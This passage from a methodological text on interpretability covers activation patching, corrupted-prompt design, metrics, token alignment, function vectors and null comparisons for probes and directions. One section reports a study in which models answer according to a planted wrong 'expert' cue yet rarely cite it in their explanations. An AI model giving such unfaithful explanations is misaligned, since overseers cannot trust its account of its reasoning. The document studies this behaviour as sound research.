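The researcher can also patch in the reverse direction, inserting a corrupted activation into a run on the clean prompt. If the logit difference falls from 4.0 to 3.5, the insertion removed an eighth of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring clean activations "denoising", which tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. They call inserting corrupted activations "noising", which tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

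The two directions give different results when components depend on each other. Suppose one head carries the rule from the demonstrations, another carries the sentiment of the query, and the model needs both to answer. If the corrupted prompt removes both pieces of information, restoring either head alone does not recover the correct answer, while corrupting either head alone is enough to lose it. Suppose instead that two heads both carry the rule and either is enough. Restoring one of them recovers the answer, but corrupting one has little effect because the other still works. A study that uses only one direction will miss one of these arrangements.

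Some heads become active only when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups compensate for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so the original head may appear less than a third as important as it is.

Restoring late activations is also less informative than it looks. A late component's clean activation already reflects the earlier computation, so restoring it may recover the answer without restoring the earlier components that produced it. In the extreme case, restoring the hidden state at the last colon after the last layer always recovers the whole answer.

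The position where patching has the largest effect also changes with depth. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted some of the numbers in arithmetic sequences and restored clean activations in a small ten-layer transformer. At the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the uncorrupted positions had the larger effects, and in the late layers nearly all the effect was at the final position. They found the same general pattern in pre-trained models. A study of changed labels should therefore patch both the label tokens and the last colon across all layers, because patching only one would show just part of the route that information takes through the model.

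### The corrupted prompt defines the question

Patching detects only the effects of the difference between its two prompts, so changing the corrupted prompt changes what the experiment tests. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, used two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changed the letter of the correct option and one that changed its content. The table gives five ways to corrupt the sentiment prompt.

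| Corruption | In the sentiment prompt | What patching can trace | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one label | Demonstration 4 becomes "positive" | How that label affects the answer | Also changes the label counts and the last label |
| Shuffle all labels | positive, positive, negative, negative | The pairing of reviews with labels | Misses components that respond only to format or label words |
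| Change the task | The same reviews, labelled "short" or "long" | Which task the demonstrations define | Also changes the label words |
| Replace the inputs | Sentences about office supplies, with the labels unchanged | The kind of input and its pairing with labels | Cannot separate the two |
| Change the query | "I would never see it again." | How the model processes the query's sentiment | Misses components that respond only to the demonstrations |

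Later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, so the choice of prompts guarantees that some patches have no effect. If the two prompts differ only in the query, patching the hidden states over the demonstrations cannot change the output. If they differ only in the label of demonstration 4, patching over demonstrations 1 to 3 cannot change it either. A zero effect in these cases is not evidence that the model ignores those tokens.

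Patching can miss essential components. According to *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, certain heads copy information about an input text to its label token, and almost as many heads do so when the label is wrong. So patching between true and wrong labels would probably miss these heads, although disabling this copying seriously damages the model's performance.

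Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, observed such an omission. Their prompts had the form "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when the corruption affected only the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when it affected the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

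It makes sense to use several corrupted prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploration, because they help identify what each component responds to. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to process. They then insert corrupted activations everywhere outside the circuit and check that the behaviour persists.

### Gaussian noise and token replacement

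A researcher can also corrupt a prompt without writing a second one, by adding random numbers (Gaussian noise) to the embeddings of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with token replacement, which, for example, changes "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". The standard deviation of their noise was three times that of the model's token embeddings.

An earlier study used noise and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in the same model. They found the same clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it nearly vanished with token replacement. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

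The two methods also identified different heads in the task with John and Mary. With probability as the metric, token replacement found one of the three name movers and three of the four heads that steer them away from the repeated name. Noise found none of the name movers and two of the four steering heads. Neither method detected any heads outside the known circuit, so they differed mainly in which of its heads they missed.

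Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise makes the model behave abnormally. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Token replacement exchanged the roles of the two names but preserved this pattern, whereas with noise the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is the clean value) but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

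This evidence is tentative and comes from one task in a small model. Noise also does not always exaggerate effects, since token replacement produced the sharper peaks on some arithmetic tasks. But the attention results are still a good reason to prefer replacement. With noise, a component may fail to restore an answer only because the noise has disrupted the components after it.

Later work has mostly followed this advice. Heimersheim and Nanda note that Gaussian noise has seen little use recently, and that the model can still answer correctly if the noise level is slightly lower. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, inserts activations from a contrasting answer by default. It can also replace activations with zeros when there is no contrasting pair, but warns that zeros put the model in an abnormal state by design.

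### Why the metric matters

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability, partly because probability can hide components that work against the correct answer. In the corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by no more than 0.03 on average. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027, close to that maximum. Patching one head known to reduce the correct name's score lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they could detect this head only by using the logit difference.

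The change in probability also depends heavily on the starting logit difference, so the same contribution can look important in one prompt and negligible in another. If we consider only the two sentiment labels, adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of "positive" by 46 percentage points when the difference starts at −1, but by less than 2 points when it starts at −6.

The logit difference also has the advantage that components that raise both answers' logits equally do not affect it. For instance, a head that promotes all sentiment words equally does not change the difference between "positive" and "negative".

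The logit difference can produce false positives, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Suppose the logit difference between "positive" and "negative" is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 when the labels are flipped. A patch that damages the model until it rates both answers equally gives a difference of 0, so it appears to have closed half the gap. Researchers should look at the two answers separately, because real restoration should make "positive" more likely, while this kind of damage mainly makes "negative" less likely.

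### Keeping the tokens aligned

Patching by position assumes that the tokens at each position have the same role in both prompts. If a tokenizer split "gladly" into two tokens but kept "never" as one, changing the query from "I would gladly see it again" to "I would never see it again" would misalign every later token by one position.

Two prompts can have the same total length and still be misaligned. If "negative" took two tokens and "positive" only one, exchanging the labels of demonstrations 1 and 2 would leave the total unchanged but shift every token between the two labels. The researcher therefore has to compare where each input, separator and label starts and ends in both prompts.

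Garg and Beck tested four kinds of corruption, but when patching pre-trained models they used only word replacement and misspelling, because deleting words or adding sentences would have misaligned the token positions in the paired prompts. Misspelling a word can also change its number of tokens, so each pair needs to be checked for matching token counts.

Dropping pairs with different lengths avoids the error but changes the sample. Common words are more often a single token, so the remaining pairs may contain simpler language than the original data. Researchers should report how many pairs they dropped and compare the model's clean accuracy on the dropped and remaining items. If too few pairs remain, they can choose replacements from a list of words with matching token counts. Zhang and Nanda accept Gaussian noise when no suitable replacement exists.

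Alignment matters less when a study patches only the final token, because the last colon is easy to find in any prompt. Researchers usually extract function vectors this way.

### Shuffled labels and function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, where they studied simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital. For each task, they collected few-shot prompts that the model answered correctly and averaged each attention head's output at the final token. We write this average as $\bar a$.

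They then shuffled the labels and ran the corrupted prompts, replacing one head's output at a time with its clean average. A head's score was the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled},\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled}).$$

They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and selected the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. Adding it at a middle layer had a strong effect in tests on six tasks.

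| Prompt | GPT-J alone | GPT-J with function vector |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| No demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |

These percentages cover only queries that the model answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations. GPT-J therefore still answered 39 per cent of them correctly once the labels were uninformative, and Llama 2 70B answered 52 per cent. On the queries a model still answers correctly, patching a head has little room to raise the probability of the correct answer. If that probability is already 0.8, for example, patching can raise it by at most 0.2.

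Shuffled demonstrations also worked much better than no demonstrations, so they must retain something useful, such as the format or the kind of answer. A head that supplies only this information will tend to score low, because the corrupted run already contains it. The procedure therefore selects heads for what they add beyond a shuffled prompt, which is only part of what a model gains from demonstrations.

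Shuffled labels remain common in this work. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) used them on 37 tasks with 100 prompts each. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) used them too, while still requiring the model to answer the clean prompts correctly.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, replaced the inputs instead. Their clean prompt for opposites pairs "Hot" with "Cold" and "Big" with "Small", while the corrupted one pairs "House" with "Cold" and "Eagle" with "Small". This removes both the relation between the words and the information that the inputs are adjectives. A head that responds only to the kind of input could score well with replaced inputs and poorly with shuffled labels, so treating the two designs as interchangeable is risky.

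As a check, Opiełka and colleagues also patched activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts. They found the same influential heads, which suggests that the selection of heads did not depend on both prompts having the same format. Like Todd and colleagues, they measured probability, so both studies could have missed heads that work against the correct answer.

### Tracing connections between demonstrations

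Function-vector studies identify attention heads at the final token but don't explain how information from the demonstrations reaches that token. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) investigated this in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, using five tasks: copying a word, capitalizing it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital, and naming an athlete's sport.

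The researchers corrupted prompts by replacing every input and output, including the query, with random words of the same token length. They left the separators unchanged. They then patched connections between positions rather than whole hidden states. When position B attended to position A, B received A's information from the corrupted run, while all other positions still received A's information from the clean run.

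The first circuit kept only the connections from each input to its own output, from the outputs to the final separator, and from the query to the final separator. The model therefore processed each demonstration independently and combined the results at the end. This circuit retained at least 85 per cent of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60 per cent on the capitalization and capitals tasks. With ten demonstrations, adding connections between demonstrations raised the retained accuracy to at least 90 per cent on every task. The same circuits reached 90 per cent in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions.

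To find out what the connections carry, the researchers used corruptions that removed progressively more information. The results below are for the connections from the demonstrated outputs to the final separator.

| Source of the patched information | Example for capitals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other correct demonstrations | Different countries with their own capitals | Accuracy preserved |
| Right kinds of words, wrong pairing | France with London | Failure on four tasks, over 90% of full accuracy retained on athletes' sports |
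| Arbitrary words | Unrelated words | Accuracy largely destroyed |

Corrupting the prompts only with arbitrary words would have shown that these connections matter, but not why. The middle row shows that they usually carry the relation between input and output, but for athletes and sports, words of the right kind are enough. This may help explain why wrong labels sometimes have little effect on performance.

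Bakalova and colleagues conclude from the first row that the connections carry no information about particular words. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they measured accuracy, which can stay the same while the logit difference falls. Accuracy is better suited to their main question of whether a circuit is enough to perform the task.

They also compared their findings with those of *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, which disabled connections to and from the separators and found that performance suffered. In Gemma, patching most of these connections did little harm on the ordinary tasks. The corrupted prompts had the same separators as the clean ones, so patching preserved information about the template, while disabling the connections removed it. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but not a certain one, because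 the studies also used different templates.

A final experiment used verbs such as "put", whose present and past forms are the same. A demonstration with such a verb fits both the past-tense task and copying. When seven of the ten demonstrations used these verbs, the full model still reached 95 per cent accuracy, but the simple circuit reached only 56 per cent, compared with 93 per cent on ordinary past-tense prompts. Adding connections between demonstrations, including some through the separators, raised the circuit's accuracy to 89.9 per cent.

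The researchers then patched the final connections from the three unambiguous demonstrations with activations from a prompt in which every demonstration was unambiguous. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the source prompt was a good example of the task. The model must therefore represent an unambiguous demonstration differently when ambiguous ones are present, and it relies on that difference. Patching the ambiguous demonstrations had little effect.

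### Blocking tokens and deleting them

Researchers can also test which tokens matter by preventing the query from attending to them. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided the demonstrations into content words, stopwords (here mainly punctuation and conjunctions) and template words such as "Article:" and "Answer:". They always left the labels visible. They tested 500 queries per dataset, with four demonstrations in each prompt.

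In the 33-billion-parameter Llama model, blocking the query's attention to the content words lowered average accuracy over six datasets only slightly, from 81.6 per cent with the full prompt to 80.1. Deleting the content words from the prompt lowered it to 70.4. Bai and colleagues conclude that information from content words reaches the query indirectly, through the template words and stopwords that follow them.

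This is plausible because a blocked content word, unlike a deleted one, can still influence other tokens in the demonstration. But deletion also changes the prompt's length and leaves ungrammatical text, so the ten-point difference may overstate the effect of the indirect route. Replacing the content words with random words of the same token length would be a better comparison.

Deleting the template words reduced accuracy to zero in every model. The drop came mostly from losing the cue to answer, since restoring the prompt's last token returned the results to their original level.

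The study also reports that blocking attention to template words lowered accuracy by 23 to 34 points in five models. These figures need checking, because in three of the models the accuracies on all four individually listed datasets are identical to those for blocking both template words and stopwords. That would mean stopwords add nothing, yet adding only stopwords to the labels raised accuracy a lot on most of the datasets.

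The results for Gemma-3 4B, averaged over three datasets, show a different pattern.

| What the query can attend to, besides the instruction and labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Content words | 18.0% |
| Stopwords | 80.4% |
| Template words | 85.6% |
| Content words and stopwords | 81.4% |

Stopwords alone are nearly enough for the model to do the task, and so are template words. Blocking only the template words therefore does little harm, but blocking both groups severely hurts performance. The same problem arises when two heads both carry the rule. A study can detect this redundancy only by blocking the groups together as well as separately.

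Bai and colleagues also replaced the template words with random strings. Using the same strings in every demonstration lowered the 33-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 68.2 per cent, and varying them between demonstrations lowered it to 64.2 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8 to 15.5 per cent when every demonstration used the same strings. Paired prompts should therefore share a template unless the study is about the template.

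### When the gap is too small

A corrupted prompt may preserve the model's answer almost completely. Suppose shuffling the labels lowers the logit difference only from 4.0 to 3.6. The gap is 0.4, and a patch that changes the logit difference by 0.2 will appear to restore half of it. If the measurement has an error of 0.2, the error on the normalized scale is

$$\frac{0.2}{4.0 - 3.6} = 0.5.$$

A component with no effect could easily receive a score of 0.5 or −0.5. This error usually comes from the choice of demonstrations rather than from rerunning the model. It matters much less when the gap is larger.

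| Gap in logit difference | Error on the normalized scale |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.10 |
| 4.0 | 0.05 |

The uncertainty is even greater when the researcher averages over prompts, because the gap is then also an estimate. If the gap is close to zero, its sign may change from one sample to the next, and a helpful component may seem harmful.

Averaging normalized scores can give too much weight to pairs with small gaps. Suppose a patch restores 2.0 of a 4.0 gap in one pair and adds 0.2 in another pair with a gap of 0.1. The normalized scores are 0.5 and 2.0, which average 1.25, so the patch seems to restore more than the whole gap. Dividing the total restoration by the total gap gives 2.2/4.1, or 0.54, which describes the two results much better.

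The best remedy for a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs is to screen the pairs before patching. The normalized error is the error divided by this gap, so if the error is 0.2, the gap must be at least 2.0 to keep the normalized error at or below 0.1. The screen should use only the clean and corrupted runs, because selecting pairs by their patching results would favour the expected result.

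If few pairs pass, the task may be unsuitable. A model can often judge a film review without demonstrations, so changing their labels has little effect. The labels "foo" and "bar" would make the model depend more on the demonstrations, and swapping the two words in every demonstration would reverse the correct answer. The gap should then be larger, if the model can learn the rule at all. However, the findings would apply to arbitrary labels and might not carry over to "positive" and "negative".

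Screening also limits the conclusions a study can support. The model depends most on the property under study in pairs with a large gap, so a head that restores the answer in those pairs may have little effect in others. Todd and colleagues excluded queries that the model answered incorrectly, but they also repeated the analysis with those queries included and found similar results. Researchers can likewise repeat an analysis with small-gap pairs included by using raw changes in logit difference, which do not require division by the gap.

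A study should report the average clean, corrupted and patched logit differences alongside any normalized score. It should also state how many pairs it started with and how many it excluded because the clean answer was wrong, the tokens were misaligned or the gap was small. If only 80 of 1,000 candidate pairs remain, readers need to know that the result describes those 80.

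## Null comparisons for directions, probes and attention heads

The analysis itself can produce a finding, even with well-chosen prompts. A researcher who fits a direction to hidden states, trains a probe or ranks attention heads will always get a direction, an accuracy or a list of top-ranked heads, even from prompts that lack the property under study. The result is therefore evidence for the property only to the extent that it exceeds a null comparison.

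### Why a method can find something in nothing

Probes need null comparisons partly because a linear classifier can almost always separate 200 hidden states perfectly if they have 4,096 dimensions, however the researcher labels them. A probe trained on 200 prompts with coin-toss labels will therefore reach 100 per cent accuracy on its training data. On new prompts, its accuracy should fall to 50 per cent, unless these share something with the training prompts, such as the same reviews. Interventions need null comparisons because almost any change to a hidden state changes the output a little, so an effect on the output is weak evidence of what the altered part of the state represents.

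A method's output can also depend on the data but not on the model. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a test of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Many of the maps looked nearly the same when the network had random weights instead of its trained ones. They also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges informative, so the maps looked convincing with either set of weights.

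### Nulls in order of strictness

Suppose the researcher suspects that the sentiment model stores the input-label mapping as a direction in the hidden state at the last colon. They run each query with true and with shuffled labels, average the differences between the two hidden states, and scale the result to length 1. They then erase this direction $v$ from the true-label runs,

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

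and find that the logit difference falls. The first three nulls in the table test this result, and the last does the same job for attention heads.

| Null | How to build it | Explanation it tests | What it leaves unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Random numbers, scaled to length 1 | Any edit lowers the logit difference | The size of the edit |
| Direction matched to the spread of activations | A random draw with the covariance of the hidden states, scaled to length 1 | Any direction along which the states vary a lot would do | The fitting procedure |
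| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The same procedure, after scrambling which prompts count as "true" | The fitting procedure creates the effect | Varies with the design |
| Random heads from the same layers | As many heads as in the finding, with the same number from each layer | Any heads at that depth would do | The heads' general importance |

A random direction of equal length is a very weak baseline for a fitted direction. In 4,096 dimensions, it typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with a given hidden state. Erasing it therefore removes a component about 1/64 as long as the state, whereas erasing most fitted directions removes far more.

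Matching the spread of activations is fairer, because hidden states vary much more along some directions than along others. The researcher draws a vector $g$ of independent normal random numbers and computes

$$v = \frac{\Sigma^{1/2} g}{\lVert \Sigma^{1/2} g \rVert},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, one with variance 1,000 and the rest with variance 1. The variance along an ordinary random direction then averages about 2, but along a matched one it averages about 340.

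The scrambled-label direction is usually the strictest of the three because it is the only one produced by the fitting procedure, which can itself create structure. Similarly, vectors extracted from shuffled prompts can provide a threshold for task vectors.

### Control tasks for probes

For probes, the equivalent of scrambled labels is a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their real task was to identify a word's part of speech from its hidden state. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn these tags by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

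$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network (MLP) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the MLP are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP also learns 92.8 per cent of the random tags. Its real-task accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that the hidden states encode parts of speech. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer barely reduced that accuracy and made the probe far more selective, while dropout, the usual method of restraining such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

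Control tasks have drawn two main objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but has only one tag in the control task. The control task may therefore be relatively trivial, and its accuracy does not cleanly measure how well the probe could do on the real task without help from the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

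The second objection affects comparisons between layers. ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6 per cent) than its first but more selective (31.4), only because control accuracy fell from 71.2 to 65.2 per cent. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, which would make the probe rely less on word identity. That is a reason to trust the second layer's accuracy more, but not evidence that the layer contains more information about parts of speech.

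In a few-shot study, the control task assigns random labels to whole reviews instead of words. Suppose a probe predicts the query review's sentiment at the last colon, and each of 60 query reviews appears with 20 demonstration sets. In the control task, each review keeps the same random label across its 20 prompts. If the researcher splits the prompts at random into training and test data, the same reviews appear in both, and the probe may score highly on the control because it learned each review's label in training. If all the prompts for a review go into the same set, control accuracy should fall to about 50 per cent. Splitting by review therefore solves most of the problem, and the control task can be used to check that it worked.

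A probe can also rely on a state's position to make its predictions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success from hidden states at several positions, and the success rate varied by position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. A stricter one shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so that position predicted success exactly as well as before. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the stricter control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

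The sentiment prompt needs the stricter control if the probe reads the labels of the demonstrations. When demonstration 4 is always negative, shuffling its label between prompts changes nothing, so the control probe does as well as the real one at that position and selectivity is zero, which shows the confound. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead swapped whole sequences of labels between inputs, which also preserves any pattern linked to position. On a bracket-matching task, its control probes scored about 0.242, which is what position alone would allow, while the real probes scored 1.000.

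According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means we cannot tell whether the probe used the property or something else. Low selectivity is not evidence that the property is absent. Even when selectivity is high, the model may encode the property without using it, so testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

### A known cue and a recovered direction

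Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested such interventions in *What Would Falsify It?* to find out whether a model that explains its answer reuses the information that caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with the cue "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. The cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. The prompt then gave X as the model's answer and continued "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The explanations attributed the answer to the cue in at most 6.4 per cent of cases.

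Text alone cannot settle whether the model used the cue without mentioning it. The study therefore looked for a direction that represents which option the cue names. It ran each question $i$ with cues for two different wrong options and modelled the hidden state at the end of the question prompt as

$$h_{ic} = \alpha_i + \beta_c + \varepsilon_{ic},$$

where $\alpha_i$ belongs to the question and $\beta_c$ to the option named by the cue. Subtracting the two runs cancels $\alpha_i$, and least squares then gives an estimate of each $\beta$. The direction for a pair of options is the difference between their estimates, scaled to length 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, these estimates predicted the differences on held-out questions with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

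Erasing the direction shifted the model's probabilities for the first token of the explanation. The table gives the shift on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Each null has three values, one for each draw.

| Direction erased in Llama-3.2-3B | Effect | Size of edit relative to the cue direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | 0.0028 | 1 |
| Matched to the spread of activations | −0.0010, −0.0003, −0.0007 | About 1.9 |
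| Fitted to scrambled labels | 0.0018, 0.0022, 0.0017 | 0.83 to 1.04 |

The result failed because the scrambled-label directions reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the cue direction's effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that this share must stay below half, including the upper end of its confidence interval. With only the spread-matched null, the result would have looked like a success, since the cue direction clearly outperformed that null in all three draws.

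The failure is less clear than these percentages make it look. The cue direction had a larger effect than each of the three scrambled directions, and the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the three draws. Perhaps a third of the effect depends on the option named. That third would still be very small, since the full effect is only 0.28 per cent of what changing the cue does. In the other two main models, the effect was not measurable in Qwen3-1.7B and was about 0.01 per cent in Qwen3-8B.

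### What scrambled labels leave behind

The scrambled-label direction probably carries some information about the cue's identity, although Eftekharizadeh describes it as carrying none. The procedure scrambled the option labels but fitted them to the same differences between hidden states, so each null direction is a weighted sum of real cue differences. The named options explain about 95 per cent of those differences, so the null direction probably lies mostly in the space that distinguishes the options.

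With seven options, that space has at most six dimensions. A random direction in six dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.4 with the target, so erasing the random direction would also remove some information about the cue. Part of the 61 to 76 per cent could therefore be a real cue effect.

The problem can be worse for the sentiment direction, which compares only two conditions. Let the difference between the true-label and shuffled-label states for query $i$ be $d_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu$ is the real effect. Scrambling the two conditions within each pair multiplies each difference by a random sign $s_i$, which gives

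$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i d_i = \bar{s}\,\mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i \varepsilon_i.$$

The average sign $\bar{s}$ and the noise term both shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and scaling the vector to length 1 undoes this shrinkage. If $\mu$ accounts for 95 per cent of the squared length of a typical difference, half of the null directions will have an absolute cosine of about 0.95 or more with the real direction, and even a genuine effect will fail the test.

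Swapping exactly half of the pairs makes $\bar{s}$ zero and removes $\mu$. Researchers should also report the cosine between the null and real directions, which would reveal the problem in any design.

If the researcher instead subtracts the averages of two unpaired groups of prompts, scrambling the group labels gives directions with roughly the same spread as the pooled hidden states. The scrambled-label null is then nearly the same as the spread-matched null, so passing both gives little more evidence than passing one.

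### Edit sizes and the one result that passed

Erasing along two directions of length 1 can change a state by very different amounts. If a state has the coordinates (30, 2), erasing along the first axis removes 30 and erasing along the second removes 2. Eftekharizadeh therefore measured the size of the edit each intervention made. Erasing $v$ from a state $h$ changes it by $|h \cdot v|$. The study also used replacement, which sets the component of $h$ along $v$ to its value in $h'$, the state from the run with the other cue. This changes the state by $|(h' - h) \cdot v|$.

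In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled-label edits were about as large as the cue edits, so their size does not explain why they produced so much of the cue edits' effect. The spread-matched edits were nearly twice as large as the cue edits but had smaller effects in the opposite direction. The difference in size makes this comparison imperfect, but the cue edits' larger effect was not due to greater size.

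The one model that passed was Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added after the other three. Replacing its cue component had an effect of 0.00047, of which the scrambled-label null reproduced only 16 to 23 per cent and the spread-matched null 1 to 4 per cent. But the cue edits were nearly three times as large as the scrambled-label edits and about twelve times as large as the spread-matched ones. If effects grow in proportion to edit size, a scrambled-label edit as large as the cue edit would have reproduced roughly 42 to 65 per cent of the effect, a range that includes the 50 per cent limit.

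This imbalance is expected. Replacement moves the state by the difference between two runs, and the cue direction was fitted to such differences, so it will nearly always receive the larger edit. The design is also ambiguous because the explained answer was always X, so changing the cue to another option also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer. The result passed in all three draws, but these used the same questions and the same cue direction, so they are not three replications. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass without changing the criterion, but does not treat it as proof that the model used the cue.

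Few-shot studies need the same audit of edit size whenever they erase or replace part of a hidden state. The researcher can rescale the null edits to the size of the real ones and report results with and without rescaling. Studies that add a task vector do not need the audit, because the edit is the vector itself, so a null vector of the same length produces an edit of the same size. Few-shot studies also face an ambiguity like the one about agreement, since flipping the labels in the sentiment prompt reverses the rule but also changes the last label.

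Eftekharizadeh reads a failed control only as "not established", meaning that this intervention, at this layer and position, did not give enough evidence that the model uses the variable. If erasing the sentiment direction has no more effect than its null comparison, the model may still use the input-label mapping at another layer, across several positions at once, or in a form that no single direction captures. A negative result is more informative if the same method has detected a known effect of similar size.

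### Random heads and mismatched donors

A ranking of attention heads needs a null comparison because some heads matter for almost any text. Researchers usually compare the selected heads with random heads from the same layers. For example, Todd and colleagues chose ten of GPT-J's 448 heads for their function vectors. If those ten were mostly in the middle layers, random heads from the whole model would be an unfairly weak comparison. When three of a layer's 16 heads are selected, the other 13 still allow 286 different random sets of three.

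Eftekharizadeh used this null in development work on Qwen3-1.7B. With a more explicit cue, the 24 highest-ranked of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer. This was 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kind from the same layers recovered. But when Eftekharizadeh scored the effect over the full sequence, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104 per cent of the effect.

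The paper's framework also calls for random components of similar general importance, but the paper matched its sets only by layer and kind. A few-shot study could also match importance by removing each head while the model reads unrelated text, measuring how much the model's predictions worsen, and pairing each selected head with one of similar importance.

Patching between prompts has a similar null comparison. Eftekharizadeh inserted activations from the original question run into the explanation run, which shifted the output by 0.194. Activations from a run with a different cue shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect was independent of the cue. In the sentiment task, the researcher can patch in activations from a true-label prompt and then from a flipped-label prompt. Only the difference between the two effects depends on the label mapping.

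### The randomization test

Measuring how much a null result varies requires many null runs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses them in a significance test. Its title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently responsive brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of regions tested.

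The researcher chooses a score $T$, such as probe accuracy, and computes it for the real material and for $B$ null versions. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The numerator counts the null runs that score at least as high as the real one, plus one for the real result. If no null run scores that high, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, the smallest possible with $B$ null runs. A p-value of 0.01 therefore takes at least 99 null runs, and 0.001 takes at least 999. Eftekharizadeh's three draws of each null could not give a p-value below 0.25, so they give only a rough idea of how the null varies. The study relied on confidence intervals over questions instead.

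*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to BERT, a 2018 language model, using 100 copies with randomized weights as the null. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers. Random layers can preserve information about which words a text contains, and a probe can often infer sentiment from words such as "awful".

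A null from randomized weights tests only whether training matters. In the sentiment task, a trained model would probably beat its random copies with or without demonstrations, so a p-value of 0.01 would not be evidence that the model uses them. To test whether the demonstrations matter, the researcher must keep the trained weights and shuffle the prompts' conditions.

With matched pairs, a permutation test randomly swaps the labels "true-label" and "shuffled-label" within each pair and recomputes the score. All queries with the same demonstration set must swap together, because they are not independent. Four sets therefore allow only $2^4 = 16$ arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value in an exact one-sided test is 1/16, or about 0.06. A p-value below 0.01 requires at least seven sets. The test should draw from all arrangements. Swapping exactly half of the pairs is useful for building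 a null direction, but in this test it would make the p-value too small.

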